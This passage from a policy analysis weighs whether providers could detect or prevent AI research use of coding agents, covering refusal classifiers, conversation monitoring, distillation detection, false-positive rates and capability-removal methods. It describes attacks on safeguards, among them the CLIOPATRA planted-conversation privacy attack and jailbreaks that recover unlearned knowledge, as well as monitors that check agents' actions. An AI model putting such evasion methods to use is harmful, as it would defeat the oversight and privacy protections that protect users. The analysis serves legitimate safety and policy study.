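Fable 5 went offline temporarily because of the American export order. In documentation stored on 24 November 2026, Anthropic still lists "frontier_llm" among the reasons for a refusal. Six models now have classifiers that can decline a request: Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5.5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic sets the safeguards for each model and category based on the model's capabilities, and does not publish which of the six apply the rule on AI development.

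It is also unclear whether the rule applies to the Mythos models. They are not on the list of models with classifiers, but at the June launch Anthropic described Mythos 5 as having safeguards lifted only "in some areas". It named cybersecurity for its security partners, and biology and chemistry for selected biologists, but did not mention AI development.

One flagged request can affect later ones. If a developer has turned on automatic fallback, Anthropic's system usually sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the model that took over, for about an hour. An engineer who triggers the classifier with one question about a training loop may get the weaker model for the next twenty questions about a web page.

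Anthropic also charges for these refusals. It normally charges nothing when a classifier stops a request before the model has written anything, but it makes an exception for three categories, including AI development, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. It justifies the exception by saying that it measured low volumes of false positives in these categories as of September 2026. It gives no numbers, and a classifier that flags very few requests can have a low volume of false positives even if most of its flags are wrong.

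Fable 5 launched at $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input. At that price, a refused request containing 100,000 tokens of project files would cost $1, plus the charge for the fallback model's answer. Testing 10,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each would cost only about $100 if the classifier refused them all. These charges might annoy a student with a large project but would probably not stop a government.

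Users of the most capable models also give up some privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, even for business customers, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives. The Decoder reported that Anthropic can keep flagged material for up to two years, and that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of Fable 5 because of the retention policy. A foreign ministry would probably be at least as reluctant as Microsoft to leave its files with an American company.

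Anthropic has not published the classifier's error rates or full rules. Before the launch, outside specialists attacked the cybersecurity safeguards, including in a bug bounty with more than 1,000 hours of testing, and Anthropic reported what they found. It has not reported any outside test or audit of the safeguard against AI research use.

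## How well could a provider detect it, and whom would it flag by mistake?

Anthropic's safeguard against AI research use has no published error rates, so the best guide is the record of similar systems. Anthropic has built tools that sort conversations by topic, catch companies that copy its models, and block dangerous biology. Each infers what people are doing from the text they send. A provider looking for AI research use would start with the same kind of text, and how much it learned would depend on how much of that text it analyzed together.

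### From one request to several weeks

A single request is the easiest evidence to check, but it reveals the least. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company checks requests as they arrive. Its classifiers are Claude models with special instructions or extra training, each used to detect a particular kind of violation during the conversation. Together they process trillions of tokens, and Anthropic tries to limit the computing power they use, so no request can get much analysis. A little is enough for some requests, such as a question about how to split a trillion-parameter language model across 10,000 chips, which reveals both the subject and the scale of the work. But a provider couldn't tell either from a request to fix a job that freezes on 64 workers. Checking single requests reduces the user's privacy only a little, because the text passes through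 the provider's machines anyway.

A whole session shows how the work develops. The engineer with the hanging job may later ask the agent which of two versions of the model better predicts the next word on a set of web pages, an odd test for a shop's recommendation model. The agent's answers can also be evidence. Anthropic's classifiers can stop a request before the model writes anything or partway through its answer.

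Anthropic's study of Claude Code sorted sessions by type of task, by who made the decisions and by whether the work succeeded, judged from evidence such as passing tests. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. A provider may therefore see every step of a repair without learning why anyone wanted it. This could change as people hand over larger tasks, which usually need more explanation. Over the study's seven months, the share of sessions spent debugging fell by nearly half, and people increasingly gave the agent tasks to do from start to finish. But users also give up more privacy in long sessions, because the agent may open log files, customer records and other material unrelated to the provider's question.

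The repository's configuration files, which the agent in the data-loader example never had to open, can show the kind and size of the model. But the provider would have to make the agent look for them, and customers could reasonably regard that as a search. The files can also reveal valuable secrets, such as a laboratory's choice of training data, its schedule and the size of its next model, and the companies that sell the leading coding agents also sell competing models. The provider could promise to keep only a label, such as "large language model", and delete everything else, but the customer would have no easy way to check.

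The provider can roughly estimate training compute from the number of chips on a cluster and how long they run, which it sees when the agent starts a run or lists the jobs. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a cluster of 8,192 chips reaches the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 35 days, while 64 chips would need more than 12 years. The provider also needs to know what the chips are being used for, since a large cluster might be forecasting the weather. It sees none of this if the engineers start their large runs themselves. Companies often keep the size of their clusters confidential, and a government might treat it as a military secret.

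The most revealing evidence is an account's pattern of activity over several weeks. Anthropic looks for cyberattacks and misuse of agents that operate a computer by summarising individual interactions and then analysing the summaries together, which can expose problems that no single interaction would show. It also compares an account's activity with typical use and with outside information, such as industry reports. Suppose a team filters web pages in March, repairs training scripts in April, and tests successive versions of a chatbot on the same questions in May. Plenty of companies do one of these jobs, but hardly anyone except a model builder does all three in that order.

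The provider has to keep records for months to see this pattern, and a summary of everything a company's engineers did in that time nearly describes the company's plans. The evidence is also incomplete unless the agent helped with most of the work on the model.

### Gaps in the record

Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not keep their requests and answers. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but the provider cannot go back later and look for a pattern across requests. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains that Anthropic's tool of the same name, which groups conversations by topic, skips trusted organisations with such contracts even in safety investigations. Anthropic later decided to keep all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, which closes much of this gap for those two models, though 30 days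 of traffic is too little to show the pattern in the example above.

A provider may also miss patterns in the work of customers who buy access through a cloud company. Anthropic's classifiers seem to run wherever its models are sold, since its rules on charging for refusals apply on every platform. But in 2024 the company ran Clio's safety investigations only on its consumer service and on part of the API traffic it sold directly. To follow a cloud customer's work over several weeks, a provider would need the reseller's records, which the reseller may have promised its customers not to share. And when a team divides its work among several accounts or providers, each provider sees only part of the pattern.

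### Sorting conversations by topic

Clio sorts conversations automatically at a large scale. For each conversation, a language model writes a short description of what the user asked for, leaving out private details. A second program turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and groups descriptions whose numbers are close. A larger model gives each group a title and a two-sentence summary. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts, and a final model removes summaries that still contain private information. Sorting 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each.

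To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had a model write 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94 per cent of them in the right broad category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. This is a good result for charting popular uses, but much less impressive for finding something rare. If one conversation in 5,000 is AI research use, a million conversations contain 200 of them, while an error rate of 6 per cent would put 60,000 conversations in the wrong category. Real conversations are also messier than artificial ones, and AI research use would be only a small part of the broad programming category, mixed in with similar work.

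Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio can't determine what a user intends and isn't useful for rare behaviour, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. It has been much better at finding coordinated behaviour. For safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and lets a few authorised staff trace a group back to its accounts. In one case, many accounts were asking for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. They found unauthorised resellers of Claude in a similar way. Before closing accounts in a group, Anthropic has people check the conversations.

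The same researchers used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had Claude score conversations from 1 to 5 for how worrying they were, then compared the average score in each group with the share of the group that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. This isn't an error rate, and averages over groups usually agree better than judgements of single conversations. The disagreements showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, the combat statistics of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons, and several groups of programming questions that touched on security or networking. The classifiers had also missed a good deal, flagging only 31 per cent of one group of role-play conversations on sensitive themes.

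The programming questions are the closest example of how a provider could mistakenly flag ordinary work as AI research. Someone configuring a firewall uses many of the same words as someone attacking one, just as the retailer's engineers share terms like "training runs", "batches" and "workers" with AI researchers.

Anthropic has since published a series of reports, the Economic Index, that sorts use of Claude by task. The September 2025 edition extended this to a large part of Anthropic's direct API traffic, most of which comes from software rather than people typing. Anthropic classified 77 per cent of business uses as automation, meaning roughly that the user hands over the task, compared with about half of the use on its consumer service. The next edition, based on conversations from November 2025, added measures such as task complexity, Claude's autonomy, and whether the use is for work,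 education or private life. The most common tasks again mostly involved coding.

These reports show that a provider can sort both business traffic and chats, and can make a reasonable guess at their broad purposes. The categories are still far too coarse for an agreement, because "coding, for work" describes both the retailer and the laboratory.

### What a summary can give away

Customers might accept this kind of sorting more readily if it kept their information private. Tamkin and colleagues audited 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the group summaries. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested Clio's privacy protection against a deliberate attack. The researchers ran a copy of Clio on their own machines, using real conversations from a public collection and artificial ones in which invented patients described their symptoms and illnesses. Acting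 as attackers, they planted conversations designed to be grouped with a chosen patient's and to make the summarising model repeat that patient's details.

The attackers knew only the patient's age, sex and one symptom, but recovered the medical history in up to 65 per cent of cases. When they claimed to have found an illness, they were almost always right. The attack succeeded less often with 100,000 conversations in the system, but it was just as precise. The automatic privacy check failed to detect major leaks.

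Anthropic told the researchers that it was working on better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it announced a pilot that lets outside researchers run studies with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and reported that hired testers could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the testers did not consider an outsider who can both plant conversations and read the published summaries. The researchers never attacked the live system, where an attacker might have to plant very many conversations, so the practical risk is uncertain. But they say the attack would work on other sensitive subjects, and a company's unreleased product is an obvious one. A provider that published summaries of a recipient's coding to prove that it had kept the rules would expose the recipient's secrets to this risk.

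### Sorting work from the inside

When Anthropic rated its own research and development in September 2026, it could start with work it already knew was AI research. A provider sorting customers' sessions first has to determine whether the work is AI research.

Anthropic also divided this work by purpose. Mint reports that in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing power for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the part that AI drove. A company that knows its own teams can therefore separate safety research from the rest, but outside readers may not know what it counted. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the same computing power as going to "safety monitoring", which is much narrower than safety work.

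The monitor that checks the actions of Anthropic's own agents analysed more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. These figures don't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous or how many dangerous actions got through.

### Catching companies that copy a model

Anthropic's best-known success at detecting model builders involved distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Outsiders have only Anthropic's account of the evidence, and Lichtenberg (2026), reporting for Fortune, presented the claims as accusations in a long dispute over where normal industry practice becomes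 fraud.

That account fits the idea that patterns across many requests reveal more than any single request. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that any company might send, asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The fraudulent accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer's agent could produce in a few days, so volume alone would not have identified most of them.

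Anthropic then tried to identify who was behind the accounts by comparing internet addresses, payment methods, timing and the technical data attached to each request. It says some of the technical data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also checked the timing of MiniMax's traffic against the company's published product plans, and found the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Other companies had seen some of the same users on their own services. Anthropic says it identified each laboratory with "high confidence", but it doesn't report how many innocent accounts it flagged and can't know how many campaigns it missed.

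Only part of this would help detect AI research use. Distillation leaves a repetitive trail because its purpose is to collect the many answers a model needs to learn from. A team that uses an agent to build its training software asks different questions every day, as any other software team does. The links between accounts and real people would be much more useful. A request to repair a data loader is hardly evidence of AI research by itself, but it deserves a closer look if it comes from the account of a laboratory's pretraining team.

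Distillation and ordinary coding help can also occur in the same account. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria to use the grades as rewards in training. An insurer testing a chatbot might have Claude grade answers in the same way.

### What biology and security suggest

A provider can reduce mistaken flags quickly, as Anthropic did with its biology classifier. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost every biology question. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a revised classifier, released in August, reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. Questions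 about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now mostly get through.

The revision cut how often users get switched to the weaker model, Opus 5, by 85 per cent, but that figure doesn't show how many of the remaining switches are mistakes. Anthropic also didn't say how many dangerous requests each version misses, only that the new one still generally catches harmful and dual-use research (work that could help either a doctor or a weapons maker). The drop was so large partly because the first version was so broad. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biologists.

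A classifier for AI research use could probably improve in the same way, up to a point. The provider could write exemptions for fraud detection, product recommendations and ready-made fine-tuning programs, and train the classifier on examples of each. That would spare many people whom a crude classifier flags for mentioning a neural network. It would not help with the data loader, because a classifier can't learn a difference that isn't in the text.

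Security work is the closer comparison, since it also consists of code. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than those on Fable 5 had at launch. The Fable 5.1 classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, because Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin for a more capable model. This suggests that mistaken flags on honest programmers may not decline steadily, because even as classifiers improve, providers may become more cautious when they release more capable models.

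Anthropic also lets all users of Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, but still blocks writing attack programs. It can do this because the first task is distinct enough from the second for a rule to permit it by name. AI research has fewer such divisions. For example, a provider could permit all work on evaluation harnesses, but that would cover an AI laboratory's harness as well as an insurer's.

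### A rare use in a million sessions

When a detector looks for something rare, many of its flags are wrong even if it is accurate. As an invented example, suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 coding sessions in a month, of which 200 are AI research use. Its detector flags 300 sessions, or 0.03 per cent of the total. Of these, 160 are AI research use and 140 are flagged by mistake. The detector has caught 80 per cent of the AI research sessions, but its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is only 53 per cent.

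The general formula is

precision = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the prevalence of AI research use, c is the share of it that the detector catches, and f is the false-positive rate, the share of permitted sessions that it flags. In the example p is 0.0002, c is 0.8 and f is about 0.00014, or one permitted session in 7,000.

If f rises to 0.1 per cent, perhaps because the provider has made the classifier harder to fool, the detector flags about 1,000 of the 999,800 permitted sessions. Precision falls to 14 per cent, which means that about six out of seven flagged users have done nothing wrong.

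Nearly all of those users will be working on machine learning rather than, say, payroll software. Suppose 20,000 of the million sessions involve machine learning, including the 200 that are AI research use. If all the mistaken flags fall on machine learning sessions, they are spread across the 19,800 that are permitted.

| | Lower false-positive rate | Higher false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI research sessions caught, out of 200 | 160 | 160 |
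| Permitted sessions flagged | 140 | About 1,000 |
| Precision | 53% | 14% |
| Share of all permitted sessions flagged | 0.014% | 0.1% |
| Share of permitted machine learning sessions flagged | 0.7% | 5% |

An engineer who trains fraud detectors for a bank and runs ten sessions a day would run about 2,200 a year. The provider's detector would flag about 16 of them at the lower rate and about 110 at the higher rate, or one every two working days. The provider could truthfully say that 99.9 per cent of permitted sessions were unaffected, but this engineer would still find the agent unreliable.

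Among machine learning engineers, the detector would disproportionately flag those who train their models on many chips, write GPU code or adapt downloaded language models. It would also disproportionately flag academics and safety researchers who study large models. A company that triggers the detector once will probably trigger it again, because its engineers keep working on the same code.

Precision also depends on whose sessions the provider is checking. If a recipient is running a large secret programme and 10,000 of its million sessions are AI research use, the detector with the higher false-positive rate catches 8,000 of them and wrongly flags about 990 others, a precision of 89 per cent. For an honest recipient with no AI research use, the same detector produces about 1,000 flags, all wrong. A small hidden programme is the hardest to judge. With 200 such sessions, the total rises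 from about 1,000 flags to about 1,160, and an honest country with a few more machine learning companies could easily reach that number too. Somebody therefore has to review the flagged cases to identify a small programme, although the number of flags alone can expose a large one.

### Finding the errors

To calculate any of these rates for a real detector, a provider has to know which sessions are actually AI research. It can have people read a random sample of the flagged sessions, or all of them in the example with 300 flags, and decide which flags were mistakes. This would give a fair estimate of precision, to the extent that reviewers can recognize AI research from the text.

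Missed cases are much harder to count. The detector missed 40 sessions among the 999,700 it did not flag, so reviewers would have to read about 25,000 unflagged sessions, on average, to find one. If they read 3,000 and found none, they could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about one in 1,000 unflagged sessions was a missed case. That would still allow up to about 1,000 missed cases in a million sessions, although the example contains only 200 cases in total. Reviewers would do better to concentrate on unflagged machine learning sessions. If all 40 missed sessions are recognisable as machine learning work, about one in 490 of those sessions is a missed case.

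The reviewers also read the same text as the classifier, so both may make the same mistake about a session like the one with the hanging job, and therefore agree. Tamkin and colleagues had a similar problem when they looked for errors in Anthropic's classifiers, because they had to treat another model's score as the correct answer.

A provider can measure its classifier's error rates on sessions whose purpose it already knows, though the rates would hold only for those sessions. A provider that builds its own models has plenty of AI research sessions from its own staff, and it could pay retailers, banks and hospitals to contribute examples of permitted work. The test might overstate how much AI research the classifier catches, since the provider's own engineers have no reason to be vague about what they are doing. It would be more reliable for false positives, because an honest retailer behaves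 much the same in the test as outside it.

Appeals provide evidence that the provider doesn't have. A retailer could show a reviewer the rest of its project, or its bill for 64 chips, and prove that the flag was a mistake. The visible refusals help, since a developer can log every one that Anthropic labels "frontier_llm". But many people will not bother to appeal if a fairly good model answers instead, and some may not want to reveal a confidential project. If 40 of 140 wrongly flagged users appeal and win, the provider knows only that it made at least 40 mistakes. It also can't learn from appeals about the AI research it missed, because users don't appeal when their requests get through.

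An outside auditor could see more than the public and might be more credible than the provider. There are precedents for this kind of access. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it read five passages omitted from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. According to Ghaffary, Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to its own employees'. Evaluators with that access could draw their own sample of sessions, rerun the classifier for AI research use and check whether the published rates are right, although neither arrangement was designed for this.

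An auditor could also find out what the code was for from the teams that wrote it. With a recipient's consent, it could choose 200 sessions at random and visit the teams that ran them. The provider would get error rates based on the real purpose of the work without seeing the recipient's projects. A recipient that was hiding something would steer the auditor away from it, so the visits would best measure how often the provider flags honest users. To estimate what the detector misses, the auditor would also need to hire people to try to evade it, and the estimate would depend on their skill and how much time they had.

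## Could a model be good at ordinary coding and poor at AI research?

A provider flags honest users by mistake because it has to guess what their requests are for. If the model were poor at AI research, the provider could answer every request normally and wouldn't need to read a retailer's files. Developers have tried to leave skills out of models, mostly in biology. They can keep the knowledge out of the training data, confine it to a part of the network they can switch off, remove it with further training, or give the model no practice at the skill.

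### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out text related to biological weapons. They had a language model list telling terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A simple program then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms. The strict version of the filter removed all of these, about 8 per cent of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier kept some harmless documents for the last stage of training. The classifier added less than 1 per cent to the computation required.

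The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers from scratch. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, in 10,000 steps. A substantial part of the filtering's effect remained, whereas a few hundred steps had usually been enough to undo earlier methods that work on a finished model.

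Resistance to retraining matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it. A recipient that uses a coding agent running in the provider's data centre can't retrain it unless the provider also sells a fine-tuning service.

Removing medicine while keeping biology is closer to the problem of removing AI research while keeping ordinary coding, since medicine and biology share so much. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried this on models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used a classifier to label individual medical tokens, then either kept the model from learning from those tokens or replaced them with blanks. With blanks, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Deleting whole documents had a far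 weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one thirtieth of the computing power. The filtered models did little better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on biology questions. Filtering also worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging because frontier models are far larger.

### Parts that switch off

A developer that filters its data needs a separate training run for every version of the model it offers. Gradient routing can avoid this. Training works by calculating how much to change each of the model's adjustable numbers after each example. The method in *Gradient Routing* (2024) blocks some of these changes depending on the example's topic, so the developer decides which part of the network learns from which text.

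Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking. It has five steps:

1. Reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject.
2. When an example is clearly about that subject, let it change only the reserved part.
3. When an example is clearly about something else, switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
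4. When the label is uncertain, train as usual.
5. After training, set the reserved part to zero.

They used it to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. This made training about 6 per cent less efficient on general knowledge. Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens of retraining, compared with 13 million after a standard method that removes knowledge from finished models. Restoring it after strict filtering of the training data also took 92 million tokens, but that filtering had removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment too.

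The method's main advantage over filtering is that wrong labels affect it less. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, unlabelled Spanish text still mostly changed the reserved part. This would be useful for AI research, where many labels would be wrong. But the retailer's recommendation code could also change the reserved part, because it closely resembles a laboratory's code.

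In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues gave each subject its own module, a small extra network inside each layer. With four modules, a layer's output is

output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + m₄E₄(h) + m₅E₅(h)

where h is the layer's input, E₁ is the core network, E₂ to E₅ are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. One training run therefore yields 16 possible versions. The researchers trained a model of 800 million adjustable numbers with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching a module off removed about as much ability as filtering would have. In further models of 50 million to 5 billion adjustable numbers, the loss of the unwanted ability grew with size, while the cost to other abilities stayed small.

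Lisp is the closest of the four subjects to AI research, but it is much easier to separate from other coding. A program can recognise a Lisp file by its name, whereas AI researchers and web developers both write a lot of Python.

In a smaller test, the same team trained a model on children's stories so that any of four topics could be switched off. With stories about deadlines switched off, the model still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model does after 61 per cent of its training. When those stories were filtered out of the training data instead, the figure was 65 per cent. This suggests that a model can learn most of what it needs for a story about a deadline from stories about other things, because the subjects overlap. It could probably learn much of AI research from other code in the same way.

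### Unlearning after training

Unlearning starts from a finished model. The developer collects examples of what the model should forget and what it should keep. Further training then disrupts the model's internal processing of the first group while leaving its processing of the second unchanged. This is much cheaper than training a new model, but the knowledge often comes back. Rathi and Radford report that current methods fail after a few steps of retraining by an attacker. According to Shilov and colleagues, jailbreaks and rephrased questions can also recover the knowledge, and a customer without access to the model's weights can try both.

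Researchers have removed a whole skill in this way. The method in *Reveal and Release* (2025) reduced a model's score on a set of short programming problems to zero while preserving its ability to solve school mathematics problems, even though the two skills use some of the same parts of the network. A provider of coding agents would need to remove a much narrower skill within programming.

*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) studies this kind of removal by making coding models forget outdated commands from software libraries. Its criteria would also suit AI research. The model has to forget the command in new situations as well as in the training examples, and keep its knowledge of other commands and of coding in general. But a developer can search for an outdated command by name and list the places where it occurs, and no such list exists for AI research.

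### The practice that Opus 5 did not get

A developer can also leave one kind of practice task out of post-training. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reports that it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks and that any cybersecurity skill probably came from general improvement. According to ITPro, Anthropic had already tried to reduce an earlier model's cybersecurity performance while training it. That model was Opus 4.7.

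The result appears to be what a provider of coding agents would want. On ordinary coding, Opus 5 scored 79 per cent on SWE-bench Pro and Fable 5 scored 80 per cent. Opus 5 was also almost level with Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, at finding flaws in open-source software. But it was much worse at turning flaws into working attacks. Given known crashes in the Firefox browser, Opus 5 produced a full exploit in 52 per cent of attempts and Mythos 5 in 88 per cent.

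It is unclear how much of the gap comes from leaving out the cybersecurity practice, because Anthropic did not publish results for a second Opus 5 that included it, and the two models may differ in many other ways. But cybersecurity skill still rose steeply with general ability across Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, even though Anthropic had not aimed for it in any of them. Anthropic had withheld cybersecurity training from Opus 4.8 too, according to Quartz (2026), and that model produced a full Firefox exploit in only 9 per cent of attempts. Anthropic also describes Sonnet 5, a smaller model, as not optimised for cybersecurity. On ExploitBench, a test built on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, Sonnet 5 produced no complete exploits, Opus 4.8 produced 2 and Opus 5 produced 99.

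The UK's AI Security Institute found an even smaller gap. An early version of Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 at attacking simulated company networks. Anthropic kept its cybersecurity classifiers on Opus 5, with nearly the same rules as on Fable 5, so it still had to judge requests even though it had left out the practice.

### Do coding and AI research scores rise together?

Several tests measure AI research skill. METR's RE-Bench (2024) compared AI agents with human experts on seven research-engineering tasks, such as speeding up a training program. OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) uses 75 past data-science competitions, and its PaperBench (2025) asks an agent to reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch. Anthropic runs its own tests, some of which resemble RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic's 2026 results allow a small comparison. The software scores in the middle column are for Fable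 5, and the other scores are for Mythos 5.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: SWE-bench Pro | 69% | 80% | 79% |
| Software: FrontierCode, main set | 46.5% | 53.5% | 53.4% |
| AI research: speed-up of training code | – | 70× | 69× |
| AI research: same test, harder version | – | 8× | 14× |
| AI research: best speed-up of low-level code | – | 431× | 449× |
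| Security: full Firefox exploits | 9% | 88% | 52% |

In these results, software and AI research scores tend to rise and fall together, though security scores don't follow the pattern. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are level on software and roughly level on AI research. Opus 4.8 trails them on software, and the older Opus 4.7 trailed them on two of the AI research tests, scoring 51 times on the training code and 372 times on the low-level code. Opus 5 did worse than Mythos 5 at forecasting a series of numbers and better at training a simulated four-legged robot, but Anthropic judged the two comparable overall at AI research and development.

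The pattern among these few models from one company probably isn't chance, even though the sample is very small, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. This is why Epoch AI can combine scores from many benchmarks into a single index of capability.

But a correlation can't show that two skills are inseparable. Taller schoolchildren tend to read better because they tend to be older, but cancelling their reading lessons would not stop them growing. Coding and AI research skills may rise together because companies keep making models more capable in general and train them for both. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about a model whose developer deliberately trained it for only one.

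The tests also cover only part of AI research. Making a program run faster is engineering with a clear score, so performance on it probably follows other coding scores closely, but skill at choosing a research question might not. Anthropic no longer relies on these tests to judge risk, because recent models beat the best human results on nearly all of them.

### Why biology is easier to remove

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best against precise knowledge that comes from a small share of training documents. A finding about a particular virus may appear in only a few papers. But to work out why a training job hangs, a model draws on what it has read about Python, networks, operating systems and parallel programs, and most of that has nothing to do with AI. It also needs mathematics that engineers and economists use, and the public documentation of free software.

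Individual words are a poor guide to whether text is about AI research, too. "Pathogen" is a useful term for a biology filter because it rarely appears in text about anything else. An AI research filter might look for "token", "batch" and "attention", but login software uses tokens, payroll systems run in batches, and the word "attention" appears in all kinds of text.

A developer could remove everything about neural networks from the training data. The agent would then be poor at helping the retailer with its recommendation model and the hospital with its letters to patients, though the provider had promised to serve both customers. The model might also learn about neural networks from the few passages the developer missed. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from short French passages in English documents.

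Researchers who favour filtering recognise the problem. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely intertwined with useful ones, such as attack and defence in computer security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Filtering out AI research while keeping ordinary programming looks more like the second, harder case.

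A coding agent can also look things up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models, which lacked this knowledge, did well when they could read the passages. Coding agents routinely read unfamiliar code and manuals and apply what they find. An engineer could put a guide to training large models in the project folder, and an agent that couldn't use it would be bad at its ordinary job.

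One of the unlearning methods that O'Brien and colleagues tested stopped models from using the biology passages, but retraining combined with the passages defeated every defence they tried. In programming, such a method would have to stop a model from using the guide for large models while still letting it use the one for recommendation systems. The developer would still have to distinguish AI research from ordinary coding, but inside the model instead of in a classifier.

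### What a provider might still withhold

A defender of the idea could accept all this and propose a narrower version, in which a provider leaves the model's ordinary programming ability alone and withholds two scarcer things, the know-how for very large training runs and the judgement about which experiments to do.

The know-how is the more promising of the two. Few ordinary customers split a model across thousands of chips, so they would lose little if the model lacked it. Much of this knowledge never gets into papers, as one of Owen's interviewees noted, so public training data probably contain relatively little of it. A model would then learn it mainly from the provider's own code and records, or from practice tasks on large clusters. The provider could keep both out of training without filtering the web. A capable agent might still work out much of it by trial and error.

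A small test in the Opus 5 card suggests that judgement and coding skill can differ within one model. Anthropic had models plan and run a 24-hour protein-design project with a budget of $10,000 and a target of 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice. It produced 17 unranked designs the first time, after giving up part of the goal, and none the second time, even though its scores on Anthropic's automated biology tests were similar to those of Mythos 5 or slightly better. But these were only three runs, on biology rather than AI, and Opus 5 failed because it got stuck checking its own work, which would be just as much of a problem in ordinary coding.

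A model that withheld judgement would also still provide most of the engineering help, which is quite valuable by itself according to Kwa's estimates.

Training a model without AI research skill and measuring how much ordinary coding ability it loses would settle the question, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The cheap version would give two copies of one pretrained model the same post-training, except that one copy would get no practice at training language models, speeding up their code or reproducing AI papers. A more expensive version would also filter the pretraining data, or route text about large training runs into a removable module.

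The researchers would then test both copies on ordinary software repairs, including the machine learning work of shops and hospitals, and on tasks like those in RE-Bench and PaperBench. They would need to repeat the research tests with manuals and papers in the project folder, and with a user who keeps telling the agent to continue. Suppose the restricted copy sped up training code 10 times instead of 70, while its score on SWE-bench Pro fell only from 80 to 78 per cent. A provider could offer that model to a recipient with some confidence. If the SWE-bench Pro score fell to 60 per cent instead, the recipient would do better with an older model. An even more convincing test would be to give each copy to a team with the same chips and compare the models the teams had built after a few months.

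The main obstacle to the experiment is model size. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. A model with 1.8 billion parameters would also fail tests of research engineering with or without filtering, so the experiment needs a model near the frontier, which few organisations have. The cheap version would need only one extra round of post-training for those that do, and a provider that hoped to sell coding help under an agreement would have a reason to pay for it.

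## Would it work better to check the customer than the task?

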